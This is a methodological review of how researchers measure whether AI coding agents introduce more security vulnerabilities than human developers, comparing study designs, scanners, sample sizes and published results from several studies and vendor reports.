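The gap in merge rates between security-related and other pull requests is 15.8 points for all agents combined, but smaller for each agent individually. The combined gap is larger because Codex, whose work maintainers merge most often, submitted most of the other pull requests but relatively few of the security-related ones. Weighting each agent's gap by its number of security-related pull requests gives an average of roughly 4 points, about the same as the gap for people.

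The acceptance figures still show that merged code is a selected sample, and that the selection differs between agents and people. They don't show whether reviewers remove vulnerabilities, because a pull request about security does not necessarily contain a vulnerability. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) has more direct evidence, but only for agents' pull requests that drew no discussion. It scanned accepted and rejected ones and found that 98.5% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities detected. Whether the number changed had no influence on acceptance, so reviewers of these pull requests were not filtering out the flaws that a scanner can detect.

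To study the code's author separately from the effects of review, researchers have to include rejected pull requests. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) describes a plan to scan the code before and after each pull request that mentions a vulnerability, whether or not maintainers merged it. The last version of a pull request may already contain repairs that a reviewer asked for, so the first submitted version is closer to the agent's own work. However, a developer may have discarded the agent's worse attempts before submitting that version.

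### Random assignment

Randomly assigning each task to an agent or a person balances skill, difficulty and every other confounder on average, including those nobody thought to measure. Any difference in vulnerability rates is then due to the agent or to chance. Furia and Torkar call such experiments the gold standard but consider them too hard to run at the scale of real software development.

Randomised experiments are now harder to run because many developers don't want to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a productivity experiment in which 57 developers listed tasks from their own projects and were randomly told whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one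 finished none of them. A security study with this design would cover only the work that developers are still willing to do without AI.

METR's suggested alternatives include giving everyone the same fixed task, paying more for a shorter and stricter experiment, and randomising developers instead of tasks. If developers are randomised, each works under only one condition, so they can't hold back tasks that suit the other. But more developers may refuse to take part, and the experiment needs more participants because developers differ so much.

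Excluding participants after they have been assigned to groups can make the groups less comparable. Jost and colleagues assigned 189 developers to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. They excluded 30 for using the wrong tools, which left 53 in each group. They then scored security only for working programs, of which 47 were written without AI, 41 with the free version and 50 with the paid one. If the weaker programmers in the free group were those who failed to produce a working program, the remaining 41 were stronger on average than the full group. A safer analysis keeps everyone in their assigned group and counts "no working program" as a separate outcome.

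Compliance is also hard to check. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), the researchers told the control group not to use AI assistants but could not guarantee that everyone obeyed. Secret use of AI would pull the ratio towards 1, as unlabelled agent commits usually do.

A good experiment can establish that an agent caused a difference for the tasks, participants and model tested. Researchers usually choose tasks in which mistakes are likely, because with 53 people per group they would learn almost nothing from tasks that go wrong three times in a thousand. The results therefore don't show how often vulnerabilities occur in everyday work.

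### Before and after, with control projects

The manager's question is about whole projects, which researchers can rarely randomise. They can instead measure each project before and after it adopts an agent. On its own this is weak evidence, because a project may adopt an agent just as a burst of work begins. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* followed four projects for 11 months and found that commits rose from 151 before the projects adopted the agent OpenHands to 752 afterwards. The paper warns against treating such figures as effect sizes.

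A difference-in-differences design compares the change in projects that adopted agents with the change in similar projects that didn't, called controls. If warnings rise 1.5-fold in the adopting projects, from 100 to 150, and 1.25-fold in the controls, from 100 to 125, the estimated effect of adoption is 1.5 / 1.25, or a 1.2-fold increase. This estimate is correct only if the adopters would have followed the same trend as the controls without agents, an assumption called parallel trends.

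In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) compared open-source projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects that had not. They dated adoption from a project's first agent pull request and matched each adopter with up to three controls that had the same main language and similar earlier activity. Projects that hadn't yet adopted an agent also served as controls for those that had. In the 401 projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, warnings from the code-analysis tool SonarQube rose about 18% relative to the controls.

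The warnings cover code quality in general, so the 18% rise is not a measure of vulnerabilities. Agarwal and colleagues also adjusted for the size of the codebase, which agents can increase, so the estimate may leave out warnings that came from extra code. They found a few significant differences between adopters and controls before adoption, which cast some doubt on the parallel-trends assumption.

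The design can estimate what happens to a project when its developers start using agents, including any change in the code people write, but it can't show whether an agent or a person wrote a particular flaw. If a team hired new developers in the month it adopted an agent, matching on earlier activity would not separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the new hires. These studies count warnings because CVEs are too rare in most projects to compare one year with the next.

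### How many commits a study needs

Suppose 0.30% of human commits and 0.45% of agent commits introduce a vulnerability that becomes known during the study. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the desired power. Here the formula gives

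n = 7.85 × (0.00448 + 0.00299) / 0.0015² ≈ 26,000

so the study would expect about 117 vulnerabilities from agents and 78 from people.

The formula treats commits as independent, but commits from the same project share reviewers, habits and security researchers. The standard correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of commits per project and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 50 commits per project and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is 1.49 and each group needs 39,000 commits. Comparing agents and people within each project can reduce this penalty, because the project's general level of risk cancels out.

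A few huge projects make the problem much worse. When projects differ in size, m is their average size weighted by size (the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes). In AIDev's curated set of 33,596 agent pull requests, 8,913 come from one repository, which alone brings m to almost 2,400. With the same ρ of 0.01, the whole set would carry no more information than about 1,400 independent pull requests. Capping the number of pull requests from each repository avoids this.

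Tracing errors increase the required sample size. If a tracer is right 60% of the time and its errors fall at random on two groups of equal size, the measured difference between the groups' rates shrinks to 60% of its true value. The sample then has to be 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8, times as large.

| Assumptions | Commits per group |
|---|---|
| Independent commits, perfect tracing | 26,000 |
| 50 commits per project, ρ = 0.01 | 39,000 |
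| The same, with a tracer that is right 60% of the time | 108,000 |

A larger sample compensates only for random errors, not for a tracer that favours one group.

### A complete study protocol

This protocol addresses the maintainer's question of whether merged agent commits introduce more vulnerabilities than merged human commits. It also includes a smaller test of code before review.

1. Register the plan. Before collecting any data on vulnerabilities, publish the question, definitions, exclusions and analysis code, as Rooijendijk and colleagues did with their plan. Test the code on data with shuffled author labels, so that nobody can adjust it towards a preferred result.

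2. Choose the projects. Recruit about 780 projects with a working process for security reports, in which agents and people both merge commits in the same months. Select them without looking at their past vulnerabilities, and draw 50 agent commits at random from each.

3. Establish authorship as the work happens. Count a commit as the agent's if it carries the agent's account or signature. For unsigned commits, ask the author within a week whether an agent wrote any of the code, and use only those where the answer is no. Some answers will be wrong, so plan to recalculate the ratio for several shares of hidden agent work.

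4. Match the commits. Pair each agent commit with a human one from the same project, quarter and language, with the same type of task and the same security sensitivity. Two assessors judge the task's type, sensitivity and size from the written request, without seeing the code or its author. Report how many agent commits have no match, because the result won't apply to that kind of work.

5. Follow every commit for 12 months after merging. At the end, audit the code from both commits in each pair with the same tools and the same budget. Count confirmed vulnerabilities with or without a CVE, since ordinary reports would probably uncover too few in a year to reach 0.30%.

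6. Confirm the flaws blind. Remove names, dates and commit messages, and run all code through the same formatter. Two security specialists then decide independently whether each flaw is real, with a working attack where possible, and a third settles disagreements. Report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. (The two reviewers in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* reached 0.97.) Ask the specialists to guess who wrote each piece of code. If they do better than chance, the blinding was incomplete.

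7. Trace each vulnerability with two different tracers, such as V-SZZ and a tracer based on a language model. Someone who can't see the authors then checks every answer, including those on which the tracers agree. With 39,000 commits per group, the sampled commits should produce about 290 vulnerabilities. Checking them would take roughly 150 to 730 hours at the speeds that Chen and colleagues and Hinrichs and colleagues reported, plus time for flaws that turn out to come from other commits. That is probably cheaper than collecting 69,000 more commits for each group.

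8. Calculate the main ratio from the pairs. Divide the number of pairs in which only the agent's commit was vulnerable by the number in which only the person's was. To get the margin of error, recalculate the ratio many times on random samples of whole projects. Report a second ratio adjusted for lines changed, separate results for each agent and model version, and the ratio that each tracer would have given without the manual check.

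9. Test the code before review. Draw about 1,140 first versions of pull requests from each group, merged or not, match them as in step 4 and have the specialists audit them blind. This is enough to detect a difference between 4% and 2%, before any allowance for clustering.

10. State in advance what each result would mean. If the main comparison found 117 vulnerabilities in each group, the ratio would be 1, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.4 after allowing for clustering. That would rule out the possibility that agents introduce twice as many vulnerabilities as people, but not that they introduce 30% more.

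## What security scans of agent and human changes show

Most published comparisons of agents' and people's code in real projects count security scanner findings. Researchers can do this without tracing vulnerabilities back to the changes that introduced them or waiting years for them to be discovered, but a finding may not be a vulnerability.

### Counting what a change adds

A scan of a whole project lists warnings for all its code, whoever wrote it. To isolate the warnings that one commit added, researchers scan the changed files before and after the commit and compare the results.

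Comparing the scans is complicated because inserting code changes the line numbers of existing warnings. Suppose the web shop's file already had a warning on line 40 about weak password storage. Commit B then inserts the two-line unsafe search query at line 25. The second scan gives two warnings, one for the query on line 25 and one for the password storage, now on line 42. Matching warnings by exact line number would make both look new.

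Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, pair an earlier warning with a later one if they have the same rule and message and are on the same or a nearby line. The rest follows from the pairs:

introduced = unpaired warnings after the commit, on lines that the commit changed

fixed = unpaired warnings before the commit

This method can still miscount when code is moved. If a developer moves an unsafe function to another file, the scan counts one flaw fixed and one introduced, although the program is as unsafe as before. This may explain why *The Quiet Contributions* found that, for every agent except Claude Code, the type of weakness its undiscussed pull requests often introduced was also one they often fixed, in about equal shares. Counting only the net change avoids this error, but it also hides cases where a pull request fixes one flaw and adds a different one.

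The number of flaws counted also depends on how far apart the compared versions are. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) compares the project before a pull request with the pull request's own version of the code. This comparison misses any flaw that one commit adds and the next removes, but a scan of every commit would count it.

### What each kind of tool detects

Pattern matching looks for suspicious patterns in code. The simplest tools search the text, for example for a quoted string assigned to a variable called `password`. Semgrep, which several of these studies use, matches rules against the structure of the code. In one project in Liu and colleagues' data, GitHub Copilot ran a system command with the option `shell=True`, which is dangerous if an attacker can add text to the command. In another, Copilot pasted a user-supplied table name into an SQL query,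 which could let an attacker run commands on the database. Each counts as one security issue, even though the system command was a fixed string that an attacker could not add to.

Data-flow analysis follows a value from where it enters the program, such as a web form, to where it could do harm, such as a database query. It avoids many false alarms about fixed strings but can lose track of a value that passes through an unfamiliar library. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) used CodeQL, a tool that does this analysis, to scan 7,703 files whose comments credited an AI tool. It found no catalogued weakness in 87.9% of them. The result is mainly of historical interest because the files were collected in February 2024 and most came from ChatGPT. The study also had no human-written files for comparison.

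Dependency scanners check the outside libraries a project uses against a database of known vulnerabilities. They measure the choice of library version rather than the quality of the code written, and the project may never use the vulnerable part of the library. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that agents chose versions with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, more often than people did. Fixing the problem required a major upgrade, which can break a program, in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of the human ones. The study counted only vulnerabilities known at the time of the pull request. A scan that uses today's database would also count a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 against a 2025 commit.

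AI auditors are language models that read code and report flaws. They can consider the code's purpose, but they may object to a change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes a pull request whose code accepted a run identifier from the user. A lookup that the pull request did not change failed to check that the run belonged to the current project, so users could reach other projects' data. A reviewer blocked the pull request because of an unrelated problem with how it displayed a secret. In a test on 12 pull requests, the commercial AI reviewer CodeRabbit blocked 10 but identified the real flaw in only 4.

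Missing authorisation checks, like the one in the web shop, are the hardest flaws for most scanners to find. Even data-flow analysis doesn't help, because no visitor's text reaches a dangerous command. The tool would need a rule that items have owners. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports a test by DryRun, a company with its own analysis tool, in which scanners differed most on logic flaws like these. If agents omit these checks more often than people do, a comparison that relies on pattern-matching scanners will make agents look safer than they are.

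### Kraishan: fewer patterns in agents' pull requests

Kraishan searched the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript lines added in pull requests for eight types of weakness, including hard-coded credentials, SQL queries built from text and weak encryption. The search did not cover missing authorisation, and it left out changes of more than 5,000 added lines. The odds ratio of 0.63 has a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.85, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

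| Group | Pull requests scanned | With any pattern | With a hard-coded credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,225 | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| All agents | 7,708 | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Codex | 4,570 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Cursor | 571 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Code | 241 | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Copilot and Devin | 2,326 | about 3.3% | about 1.5% |

(The last row follows from subtracting the other agents from the total.)

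The result depends heavily on Codex. Without it, 3.5% of the agents' pull requests contain a pattern, and the odds ratio is about 0.76 with an interval of 0.55 to 1.05, which is consistent with no difference. Claude Code's high figure comes from only 23 pull requests, so its true rate could be from about 6% to 14%.

The 1.7-point gap between agents and people also depends on two of the eight types of pattern. Agents' pull requests less often contained hard-coded credentials (by 1.3 percentage points) and code that runs text as a program (by 0.6 points, 0.2% against 0.8%). Together these differences are slightly larger than the whole gap. On the other six types combined, agents and people hardly differed.

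Kraishan's comparison of patterns per line adds little to the percentages of pull requests with at least one pattern. It uses Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random agent pull request has a higher density of patterns than a random human one, minus the chance of the reverse. More than 95% of human pull requests and most agent ones have a density of zero, so most pairs are ties and delta is almost the same as the difference between the two groups' percentages. For Codex, 2.5% minus the human 4.6% is −0.021, and the reported delta is −0.02. For Claude Code, the difference is 0.049 and the reported delta is 0.05. These values are "negligible" by the usual convention because patterns are rare, and they don't show how many patterns each group writes per 1,000 lines.

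The scans probably also cover many agent pull requests from outside the shared repositories. If all 7,708 scanned agent pull requests were among the 9,750 from shared repositories, 79% of the 9,750 would have contained code in the three languages, compared with 30% of the human pull requests.

Kraishan also counted how often developers reverted merged pull requests within 90 days. They reverted 6.1% of Codex's, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the human rate. Developers revert changes for many reasons, so revert rates are weak evidence about security.

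### Xia and Miller: more findings per line in agents' commits

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) studied commits merged into 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Each project had at least 10 pull requests from agents, at least 10 from people, and at least three months of agent activity. Xia and Miller identified agent commits by names, email addresses and signatures. The average project had 170 agent commits and 1,861 human ones.

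The study ran Semgrep and OSV-Scanner, a dependency scanner, on the changed files before and after each commit. Its model divides the number of new findings by the number of relevant lines changed and gives each project its own baseline.

| New findings | Agent rate / human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, all | 1.14 | 1.08–1.21 |
| Semgrep, high severity | 1.51 | 1.33–1.70 |
| Dependencies, all | 1.10 | 1.06–1.15 |
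| Dependencies, high severity | 1.15 | 1.08–1.23 |

For Semgrep, the severity is a rating attached to the rule, not a judgement of the particular piece of code.

False alarms could hide a larger difference. Suppose people write 0.2 real flaws per 1,000 lines and agents write 0.4, and the scanner adds 0.6 false alarms per 1,000 lines to both. The totals are 0.8 and 1.0, so a true ratio of 2 appears as 1.25. But if agents' coding style sets off more false alarms, a ratio of 1.14 could appear with no difference in real flaws. Xia and Miller did not report checking the findings by hand, which would distinguish these cases.

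The intervals may also be too narrow because the model treats findings as separate events, even though one commit can repeat the same unsafe line dozens of times. In Liu and colleagues' data, commits that introduced at least one security issue introduced 4.4 on average. Xia and Miller tested for excess variation but did not publish the result.

They also followed each added line until a later commit changed or removed it. The hazard ratios below compare how soon agents' and people's lines were changed or removed, grouped by the purpose of the later commit.

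| Purpose of the later commit | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Any correction | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |

Security fixes may therefore change agents' lines anywhere from 18% less often to 75% more often than human lines. The measure is also indirect, because a fix may edit harmless lines next to the flaw, and a fix that only adds a missing check changes no existing lines.

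The evidence on bug fixes is clearer. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Some of this gap may come from who maintains the code. Agents made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines, and Khosravani and Mockus found that Claude Code's commits are more often bug fixes than human commits in the same projects. Lines that agents maintain could therefore be changed by more bug-fixing commits without having more bugs.

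Review seems to matter, though the evidence covers all maintenance, not just security fixes. When a project's share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, the hazard ratio for any change to agents' lines was about 6% higher. Review and five other project characteristics explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit the next month was a correction were about 8% higher.

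### Why the two studies disagree

| | Kraishan | Xia and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2024 to July 2025 | May 2025 to May 2026 |
| Agents | 59% Codex among those scanned | Agents that leave a name or signature in commits |
| Label | On the pull request | On the commit |
| Tool | Text patterns of eight types | Semgrep and OSV-Scanner |
| Languages | Python, JavaScript and TypeScript | Not limited to these three |
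| Unit | Pull requests with at least one pattern | Findings per line changed |
| Projects | More than 100 stars | At least 10 stars and regular work by agents and people |
| Code | Merged or not | Merged only |

The choice of unit probably doesn't explain the disagreement. In Kraishan's data, every agent's median pull request is longer than the median human one, so dividing by lines should make agents look even better and widen the disagreement. Medians don't determine the totals, but anyone could calculate those from the released data.

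Commit length could distort Xia and Miller's ratio in either direction. Their model assumes that a commit twice as long has twice as many findings. If findings instead grow as lines to the power 0.7, which is Beale's estimate for repairs to the Linux kernel, and agents' commits are twice as long as people's, length alone would lower the agents' rate per line by 19%. The measured ratio of 1.14 would then correspond to about 1.40 for commits of equal length. If agents' commits are shorter, the corrected ratio would be below 1.14. The paper doesn't give the commit lengths.

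The mix of agents could reverse Kraishan's result. Searches for signed commits find little of Codex's work and a great deal of Claude Code's. Among the commits by Claude Code, Copilot and Devin in Khosravani and Mockus's census, 39% were Claude Code's, 51% Copilot's and 10% Devin's. Weighting Kraishan's rates by these shares gives 5.7% for agents, compared with 4.6% for humans. With Claude Code at the low end of its range, the agent figure is about 4.4%, close to the human rate. These rates are per pull request, though, and Claude Code's pull requests are so long that its rate per line may not be high. Xia and Miller's data could show whether their ratio differs between agents, but they published only the combined figures.

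Claude Code's higher rate may reflect the work people give it. Kraishan points out that users choose which agent to use for which job, and that separating the agent's effect from that of the tasks would take data on each agent's mix of tasks.

The choice of tool explains at least part of the disagreement. Kraishan's gap comes from two types of pattern, so a tool that mostly weights other weaknesses would show little or no advantage for agents, and could show a disadvantage if agents do worse on weaknesses outside Kraishan's eight types. But the tool can't be the only factor, because Baumann and colleagues, who also used Semgrep, found a ratio of 3.8 per line, in the same direction as Xia and Miller's but far larger.

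Neither study reports its security results by month or language. Their periods overlap from May to July 2025, so restricting both datasets to those months and the three shared languages would test these explanations. The period alone could explain the change only if later agents wrote less secure code than earlier ones, or if people gave them riskier work.

Researchers could also use Kraishan's data to test the effects of review and project selection, by keeping only merged pull requests from the 810 shared repositories. The most direct test would be to run both detectors on the same changes, which would require no new data because both studies released their materials.

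### Large scans with no human group

Liu and colleagues scanned 302,579 commits with explicit signs of AI authorship, from 6,299 repositories. They found 22,687 new security issues in 5,142 of the commits (1.7%). The average number of new issues per commit ranged from 0.043 for Devin to 0.103 for Claude. They deliberately left out a human comparison group because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, and an unreliable baseline could bias the result.

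The AI commits introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed. That ratio is no reason to think AI commits are worse than human ones, because people also tend to add more findings than they remove. In Baumann and colleagues' data, human-only commits introduced three findings for each one they removed.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues by hand and judged 85.9% of them real. That figure mostly describes code quality problems, because only 4.7% of all issues in the study concerned security. A random sample of 99 would contain about five security issues, too few to estimate how often Semgrep was right. More than a third of the security issues came from a single rule about joining parts of a file path, which is dangerous only if an attacker controls one of the parts.

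Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, used language models to judge 4,022 agent pull requests from AIDev. They reported at least one security smell in 38.9%, about 13 times Kraishan's figure for agents from the same collection. The figures differ because the studies examined different files and problems. Sakib and colleagues selected high-risk files, such as shell scripts and automated build settings, and 82.3% of the smells they found concerned the supply chain. Most of those were outside components used without specifying an exact version, which Kraishan's patterns don't cover.

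The judges agreed well with human labels, with a precision of 0.908 and a recall of 0.775. But correctly labeled findings weren't always real dangers. Of 272 secrets that counted as valid findings, only 74 were genuine credentials. This matters for Kraishan's result because hard-coded credentials account for most of the difference between agents and people, and a search for text patterns can't distinguish a live password from a placeholder.

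Sakib and colleagues had no separate group of human pull requests either. But people also add commits to pull requests that agents open, and the study found that people had introduced 67.6% of the 74 genuine secrets. We can't calculate a rate from this share without knowing how much people and agents each wrote in those files. Reviewers and automated tools failed to report 60 of the 74 secrets before the code was merged.

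### What checking every finding adds

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited whole applications and then tested whether the reported flaws were exploitable. They randomly chose 200 live web applications in which AI had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. The developers had used Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. Four AI auditors examined each application, one for each pairing of two agents with two sets of security instructions.

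| Stage | Reports left |
|---|---|
| Raw reports from the four auditors | 11,150 |
| After merging duplicates and keeping only flaws that AI introduced | 2,125 |
| After an agent traced each flaw and tried a harmless attack | 1,287 |
| After two researchers confirmed each flaw | 1,186 |

Stopping at the second stage would have overstated the number of vulnerabilities by 79%. Two outside researchers audited 20 applications without seeing the reports and found no flaws that the auditors had missed. The auditors found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application.

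Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one confirmed vulnerability. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the applications, mostly because of missing or incomplete authorisation checks. In one application, an agent added a check for a valid key to a new group of pages but left 11 older handlers without it. Scanning that commit for dangerous patterns would find only the new check, not the handlers that lacked it. In another application, the login code accepted any password, with a comment to add the password check later.

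Deng and colleagues had no human-written applications for comparison. Their thorough audit of new web applications found 0.41 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. This is about seven times the 0.06 known CVEs per 1,000 added lines in Perl and colleagues' data, but those CVEs are flaws that people happened to report in established C and C++ projects. A fair comparison would need the same audit of similar applications written by people.

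Deng and colleagues followed the audit with an experiment on how much the user's instructions matter. They recreated the situations in which 70 of the vulnerabilities had arisen and asked an agent for the same feature again. With a short request, the same or a similar flaw returned in 25.7% of runs. Asking for code "ready for production" lowered this to 11.0%, while a detailed technical request raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the specification more literally. A ratio measured in real projects therefore partly reflects how their developers phrase requests.

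### Figures from security companies

Two widely quoted figures come from companies that sell products for checking AI-written code. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI help with 150 that showed none. The company's review tool flagged an average of 10.83 issues of all kinds per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one, a ratio of about 1.7.

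In CodeRabbit's press release, AI pull requests had 1.5 to 2 times as many security issues overall as human ones, and TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output* reports 1.57 times as many. The headline figure, "up to 2.74×", is a maximum. These ratios compare issues per pull request, without adjusting for length. If the AI pull requests were 1.6 times as long, the number of security issues per line would be about the same. CodeRabbit also acknowledges that some of the pull requests it counted as human may contain AI-written code.

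Apiiro's *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses data from several thousand developers at very large companies. AI-generated code introduced more than 10,000 new security findings in June 2025, ten times as many as in December 2024. This increase is in the monthly total, so if the amount of AI-generated code also grew tenfold in those six months, the rate per line did not change.

Dividing the tenfold rise by the fourfold increase in speed doesn't produce a rate either, because the two figures have different baselines. The tenfold rise is from one month to another, while the speed figure means that AI-assisted developers made three to four times as many commits as colleagues who didn't use AI. Apiiro also reports that AI-assisted developers exposed certain cloud credentials nearly twice as often as those colleagues. If that is a rate per developer, they exposed credentials about half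 to two-thirds as often per commit.

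## What later fixes and CVE records show

Unlike a scanner finding, a later fix shows that a developer found something worth repairing, and a CVE record usually shows that somebody accepted a flaw as a vulnerability. Several research groups have traced such fixes and records back to agents, but most traced ordinary bugs. The groups that started from CVEs did not count how much code agents and people had written.

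### Bug fixes traced to agents

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, by Khosravani and Mockus, reports the figures most favourable to agents. Its SZZ ratio is below 1 when human bug fixes come just after an agent's commits to the same file less often than the agent's share of all commits would predict.

| Agent | SZZ ratio | Agent's commits reverted | Human commits reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
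| Claude Code | 0.33 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenHands | 0.38 | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Aider | 0.56 | 0.17% | 0.90% |

The previous commit to a file may not have changed the faulty lines. If an agent corrects the web shop's footer text in August and a person repairs the search query in the same file in September, the method attributes the faulty query to the agent.

Khosravani and Mockus compared this shortcut with ordinary line-by-line blame on 357 pairs of a fix and a file. The comparison provides almost no evidence that the shortcut can identify agents' bugs, because very few bugs were attributed to agents. Line-by-line blame attributed the bug to an agent in about four pairs (1.1%), and the shortcut did so in about seven (2.0%). The two methods agreed on whether an agent or a person had introduced the bug in 99% of pairs, but labelling every bug as human would also have matched line-by-line blame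 99% of the time.

The archive Khosravani and Mockus used also lacked 15% to 46% of the most recent commits, so the previous commit on record was often not the actual previous one. If a project had only recently adopted an agent, the older commit used instead was more likely to have been written by a human. For this reason, they call the SZZ ratios their weakest evidence on code quality and recommend measuring them again on live repositories.

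Counting only the fixes that people made also biases the comparison. Suppose agents make 20% of a project's commits and introduce 20 of its 100 bugs, so they introduce bugs at the same rate as people. Agents then fix 10 of their own bugs and 8 of the people's. If people fix the rest, their fixes cover 10 agent bugs and 72 human ones. Agents' share of the counted bugs is then 12%, or 0.61 times their share of commits. Agents seem to repair much of their own work, as Xia and Miller found. When Xia and Miller counted everyone's fixes, bug-fixing commits changed lines written by agents more often than lines written by people.

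The study's other measures are inconclusive. OpenHands has a low SZZ ratio, but developers reverted its commits more often than human ones. In 18 of 20 projects, bug fixes made up a larger share of all commits after the project adopted Claude Code, with a median rise of 9.9 percentage points. This could mean the code had more bugs or that developers used the agent to fix old ones. Khosravani and Mockus favour the second explanation.

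*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compares 2,275 agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from the same projects and periods, which is a better design for this question. The share of pull requests that introduced a bug was similar for both groups or lower for agents, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

The samples are large enough to make that result informative about bugs. If 10% of each group's pull requests had introduced a bug, the study could have measured the difference between the groups to within about 1.7 percentage points. However, the study stopped collecting data on 20 November 2025, and OpenAI had released Codex only that May. Codex had opened about three-quarters of the merged agent pull requests available for sampling, so people had at most six months to find bugs in most of the agents' work. They had equally little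 time to find bugs in human pull requests from the same periods, so the comparison is fair but covers only bugs that people find quickly.

The post by swatiahuja1 reports an odds ratio of 0.57 for bugs from agents steered by a person. It covers 112,382 commits, but from only 28 repositories.

### Why a low bug rate does not settle the security question

Suppose people introduce 100 bugs, 5 of which are vulnerabilities. For the same amount of work, an agent also introduces 100 bugs, but 10 are vulnerabilities. The agent's bug rate is the same, but its vulnerability rate is twice as high. Because vulnerabilities are a small share of all bugs, even a precise comparison of bug rates could miss a large difference in security.

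There is also reason to expect the two rates to differ. Agents often run a project's tests and keep working until they pass, which removes bugs that break a feature. But a page that shows any customer's invoice to any visitor will still pass unless a test checks whether a visitor can open someone else's invoice. An agent could therefore become very good at avoiding bugs that break features without getting better at avoiding security flaws like this one.

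The sample of 2,275 pull requests per group is also too small to study vulnerabilities directly. In Perl and colleagues' data, 3.7 of every 1,000 commits introduced a vulnerability. If each pull request counts as one commit, each group would contain about eight known vulnerabilities after many years at that rate. If both groups had exactly eight, the 95% interval for the ratio between them would run from about 0.4 to 2.7.

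Searching commit messages for keywords also misses some bug fixes. Khosravani and Mockus used this method, and in a checked sample of 288 commits it found 82% of the real fixes. The other 18% may include a disproportionate number of security fixes, since maintainers can describe a repair vaguely, as "tidy up path handling" for example, to protect users who haven't updated yet. If this is equally common for agents' and people's mistakes, missing these fixes lowers the counts without changing the ratio. But if maintainers hide flaws in their own code and openly describe those in an agent's, the agent will look worse.

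### How the Vibe Security Radar works

The best-known attempt to start from vulnerabilities instead is Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list of vulnerabilities that AI tools helped to introduce. A systems security laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology runs it. The Vibe Security Radar method page describes a largely automatic process:

1. Load security advisories in bulk from OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, and from GitHub's advisory database.
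2. Find the fixing commit through links in the advisory or in the US national vulnerability database. If there are none, search GitHub for the CVE number.
3. Have a language model read the fix and work out the cause of the vulnerability and which files matter. Run `git blame` on those files only.
4. Check each commit that blame returns for the signature of one of 40 AI coding tools. Ignore routine bots, such as those that update libraries.
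5. Have a language model decide whether each signed commit really introduced the vulnerability, and drop the case if none did.

According to its code repository, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* also retrieves the original commits of squashed pull requests from GitHub. Its last step has two parts. A quick screening, with a precision of about 80%, removes cases in which the agent's commit was clearly unrelated. A second model can then make up to 50 tool calls to investigate the repository. It must decide whether AI-written code "helped cause" the vulnerability, which is a broader test than whether AI introduced it, so an agent that wrote half of a faulty condition could count.

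One listed case closely resembles the invoice download in the web shop. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, could receive files through the chat service Feishu. Its code put an identifier from the message directly into the path of a temporary file, so an attacker who controlled the identifier could write files elsewhere on the computer. The radar attributes this flaw, CVE-2026-22171, to Claude Code. It also attributes to Claude Code a flaw in the program MyTube that let a stranger become an administrator by registering a passkey without logging in.

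The process is better at removing commits wrongly attributed to agents than at finding agent commits it missed. The language model can reject an agent's commit that blame returned by mistake, but if blame wrongly returns an older human commit, the case never reaches the model because that commit has no agent signature. An unprotected handler added by an agent is especially easy to miss, because blame cannot trace a fix that only adds a check. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) also used an agent to trace vulnerabilities back from their fixes, but treated automatic attribution as too unreliable to accept without separate validation.

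### What the radar has counted

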